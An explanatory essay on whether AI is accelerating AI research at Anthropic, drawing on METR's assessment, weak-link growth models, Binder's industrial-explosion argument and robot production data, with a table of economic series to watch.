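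*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration and found no bottleneck holding back progress. But progress on messier tasks, which are hard to grade automatically, may not have sped up as much. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Still, METR's estimate is more convincing than figures on the amount of code because it measures how capable the finished model is. Firms that adopted coding agents wrote much more code but completed few additional projects.

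Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the difference. The company based its decision on its expectations for future models and its general pace of improvement, rather than on how its current models had performed. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and Anthropic hasn't published enough evidence for others to judge it.

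METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, lean towards thinking it hadn't.

### How much faster researchers must work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on training compute as well as on better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods must arrive two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments to find these methods, and Cotra assumes that it matters as much as their labour:

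speed of finding better methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the speed with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. If each new model increases the speed-up further, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

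The public might notice a takeoff late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when the data include its unreleased models. Anthropic has admitted to investors that it once identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

Faster progress also doesn't prove that AI is improving AI. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capability index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period starts at about the same time, so the 2024 speedup probably doesn't explain the latest one. But another new training method could produce a similar jump without any feedback from AI to AI research.

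### Weak links in the economy

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, all of the work is necessary, and AI makes ten of those hours ten times faster. The job now takes 91 hours, so the same staff can do about 10% more jobs. Even if AI did the ten hours' work instantly, the job would still take 90 hours, so the gain can't exceed about 11%.

Economists call the remaining work a *weak link*. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the two camps disagree about growth largely because economists see such bottlenecks as a serious constraint. Computers are a good precedent. The economist Charles Jones, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist (2026), observes that a desk computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive.

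Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much GDP would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some of the economy's work:

GDP after / GDP before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that goes to the automated work, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between different kinds of work. At σ = 0.5, the formula gives the same 11% limit as the example. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which lowers the limit.

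| Work that becomes infinitely productive | Gain in GDP if σ = 0.5 | Gain in GDP if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 2% | 0.9% |
| A tenth of GDP | 11% | 4.6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 50% | 19% |

Automating software completely over five years would therefore add less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Automating all cognitive work over ten years would add nearly 1.8 points a year, almost doubling American growth from its usual 2%. The effect on the economy would be hard to see at first, but it could soon become obvious if automation spread from software to other cognitive work.

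The timing of a takeoff depends on how quickly people automate the next weak link. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if machines keep improving at their historical rate. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Bayesian Investor (2026) finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

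Harm might appear before growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its risks arrive sooner, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. Someone with an AI that is superhuman at software could attack the financial system long before the same AI made hospitals or builders much more productive.

The weak-link view is compatible with a takeoff in AI research, since progress at a few companies could double while GDP hardly changed. The two conflict if AI research has weak links of its own. Under Cotra's square root, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of experiments. If σ were instead 0.5, with labour and experiments equally important, even unlimited labour could only double the speed of finding better methods, which is the bottom of Cotra's range. METR did not find bottlenecks, which supports Cotra's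 view, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

### Physical production

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes an AI that can do any remote job as well as a person at a competitive cost. Binder argues that such an AI could also control machines, since industrial arms have long been strong and precise enough and have mainly lacked something to guide them. Robots still struggle with jobs such as fitting cables in cars, so the argument depends heavily on whether better control would solve this. If it did, a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

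Binder then uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, imply that a fully automated economy could double its physical output in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Building many more factories makes little sense today because there would be nobody to staff them, but an economy that can manufacture its own workers can reinvest most of what it produces.

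The start would be slower. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell, and factories might hire more people for a while. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

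Binder argues that weak links would not stop this, because people who lose their old work can do the tasks that machines can't. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This is a fair objection to the table above, which leaves everything outside the automated work unchanged. If AI took over all cognitive work, which earns half of all wages, and everybody who did it moved into the remaining jobs, GDP would rise by about 48% instead of 19%, with σ at 0.3. That assumes former accountants can wire houses as well as electricians, so the true gain would be smaller for years.

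Binder also counts goods and leaves out most services. Steel and robot output could double while GDP grew much less, because goods would become cheap and people would spend more of their money on services such as child care.

Robot production is far from Binder's path. Epoch AI finds that it doubles about every three years on average, though production of some types grows much faster. Supplies of high-precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, currently limit humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. That is 30 times current output, which implies that about 17,000 are made a year now. Reaching ten million a year would take more than nine doublings, or about 28 years at the average pace. Reaching it in five years would require output to double every six or seven months. Binder's robots need not be humanoid, however, so a count should include other types too.

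Production could also speed up before robots are ready. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill expect an industrial explosion to begin with AI directing human labour. The early sign would then be higher output from ordinary factory workers, which would not show up in a count of robots.

### Why the order could change

The sectors that adopted AI early would not necessarily lead a takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, partly because those of earlier technologies did, but some of the causes of delay might disappear.

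If AI became able to check its own work reliably, software would lose much of its advantage over law, accounting and management, where people now do most of the checking. The remaining differences in adoption would come mainly from licences, liability and equipment. But users would need evidence that the AI's checks work, and where mistakes take years to appear, that evidence would take years to collect. One model checking another could also miss errors, because the two can share blind spots. There is little sign of such a change so far, and Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much as progress on those in its benchmarks.

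New firms could also transform a slow sector even if existing firms work exactly as before. If newcomers start with 1% of a market and double their share every year, they will have 16% after four years. A survey that counts firms might show little change, because the newcomers could be few. Newcomers are more likely to grow this fast in retail or film production than in hospitals, banking or electricity, where they need a licence, expensive equipment or both.

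Governments could change the order in which sectors adopt AI most abruptly, since they can waive their own rules and accept risks that a private company would avoid. Use of the Pentagon's chatbot site rose quickly after approval. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. A government that feared a rival would therefore hesitate to hold back. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might lose the race to build the most capable AI but still win industrial dominance.

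A state could probably push AI into defence faster than into energy. It can order its staff to use new software. It can also approve power stations faster, but they still take years to build. But military use may be secret, in which case the public would see only the budgets.

### Series to watch

Each position predicts an order in which measurable things should change.

| Position | First | Second | Last | What would count against it |
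|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and AI research | Benchmark scores of the newest models, including unreleased ones, for a given amount of training compute | Scores on messy tasks, then AI companies' revenue | Productivity in sectors with much physical or licensed work | AI does a growing share of the research, but progress falls back to its pace before October 2025 |
| Weak links | Prices of software and other automated services, which fall | Wages and spending in work that people still do, which rise | Productivity across the economy | GDP per person rises more than 50% above its old trend while AI does only a third of the economy's work |
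| Physical production | Orders and prices for machine tools, robot parts and factory construction | Robot output, then electricity generation | Prices of consumer goods, which fall | AI can do nearly every remote job, but three years later robot output still doubles only every three years |

AI companies' revenue is easy to track but gives little evidence about which position is right. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 when Todd wrote. Anthropic alone took in roughly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a CNBC report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. That is more than in the first half of the year, but a whole year at that rate would come to $68 billion, or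 about 0.2% of American GDP. Revenue could therefore grow several-fold more and still be consistent with the weak-link view.

Some of the other series can rise for unrelated reasons. Building data centres adds to GDP and electricity use even if the AI inside them makes nobody more productive. Robot sales rise when car makers build new plants, as in China and Brazil. A better test of Binder's prediction would be to track how much of the new electricity goes to factories and how many people those factories employ per unit of output.
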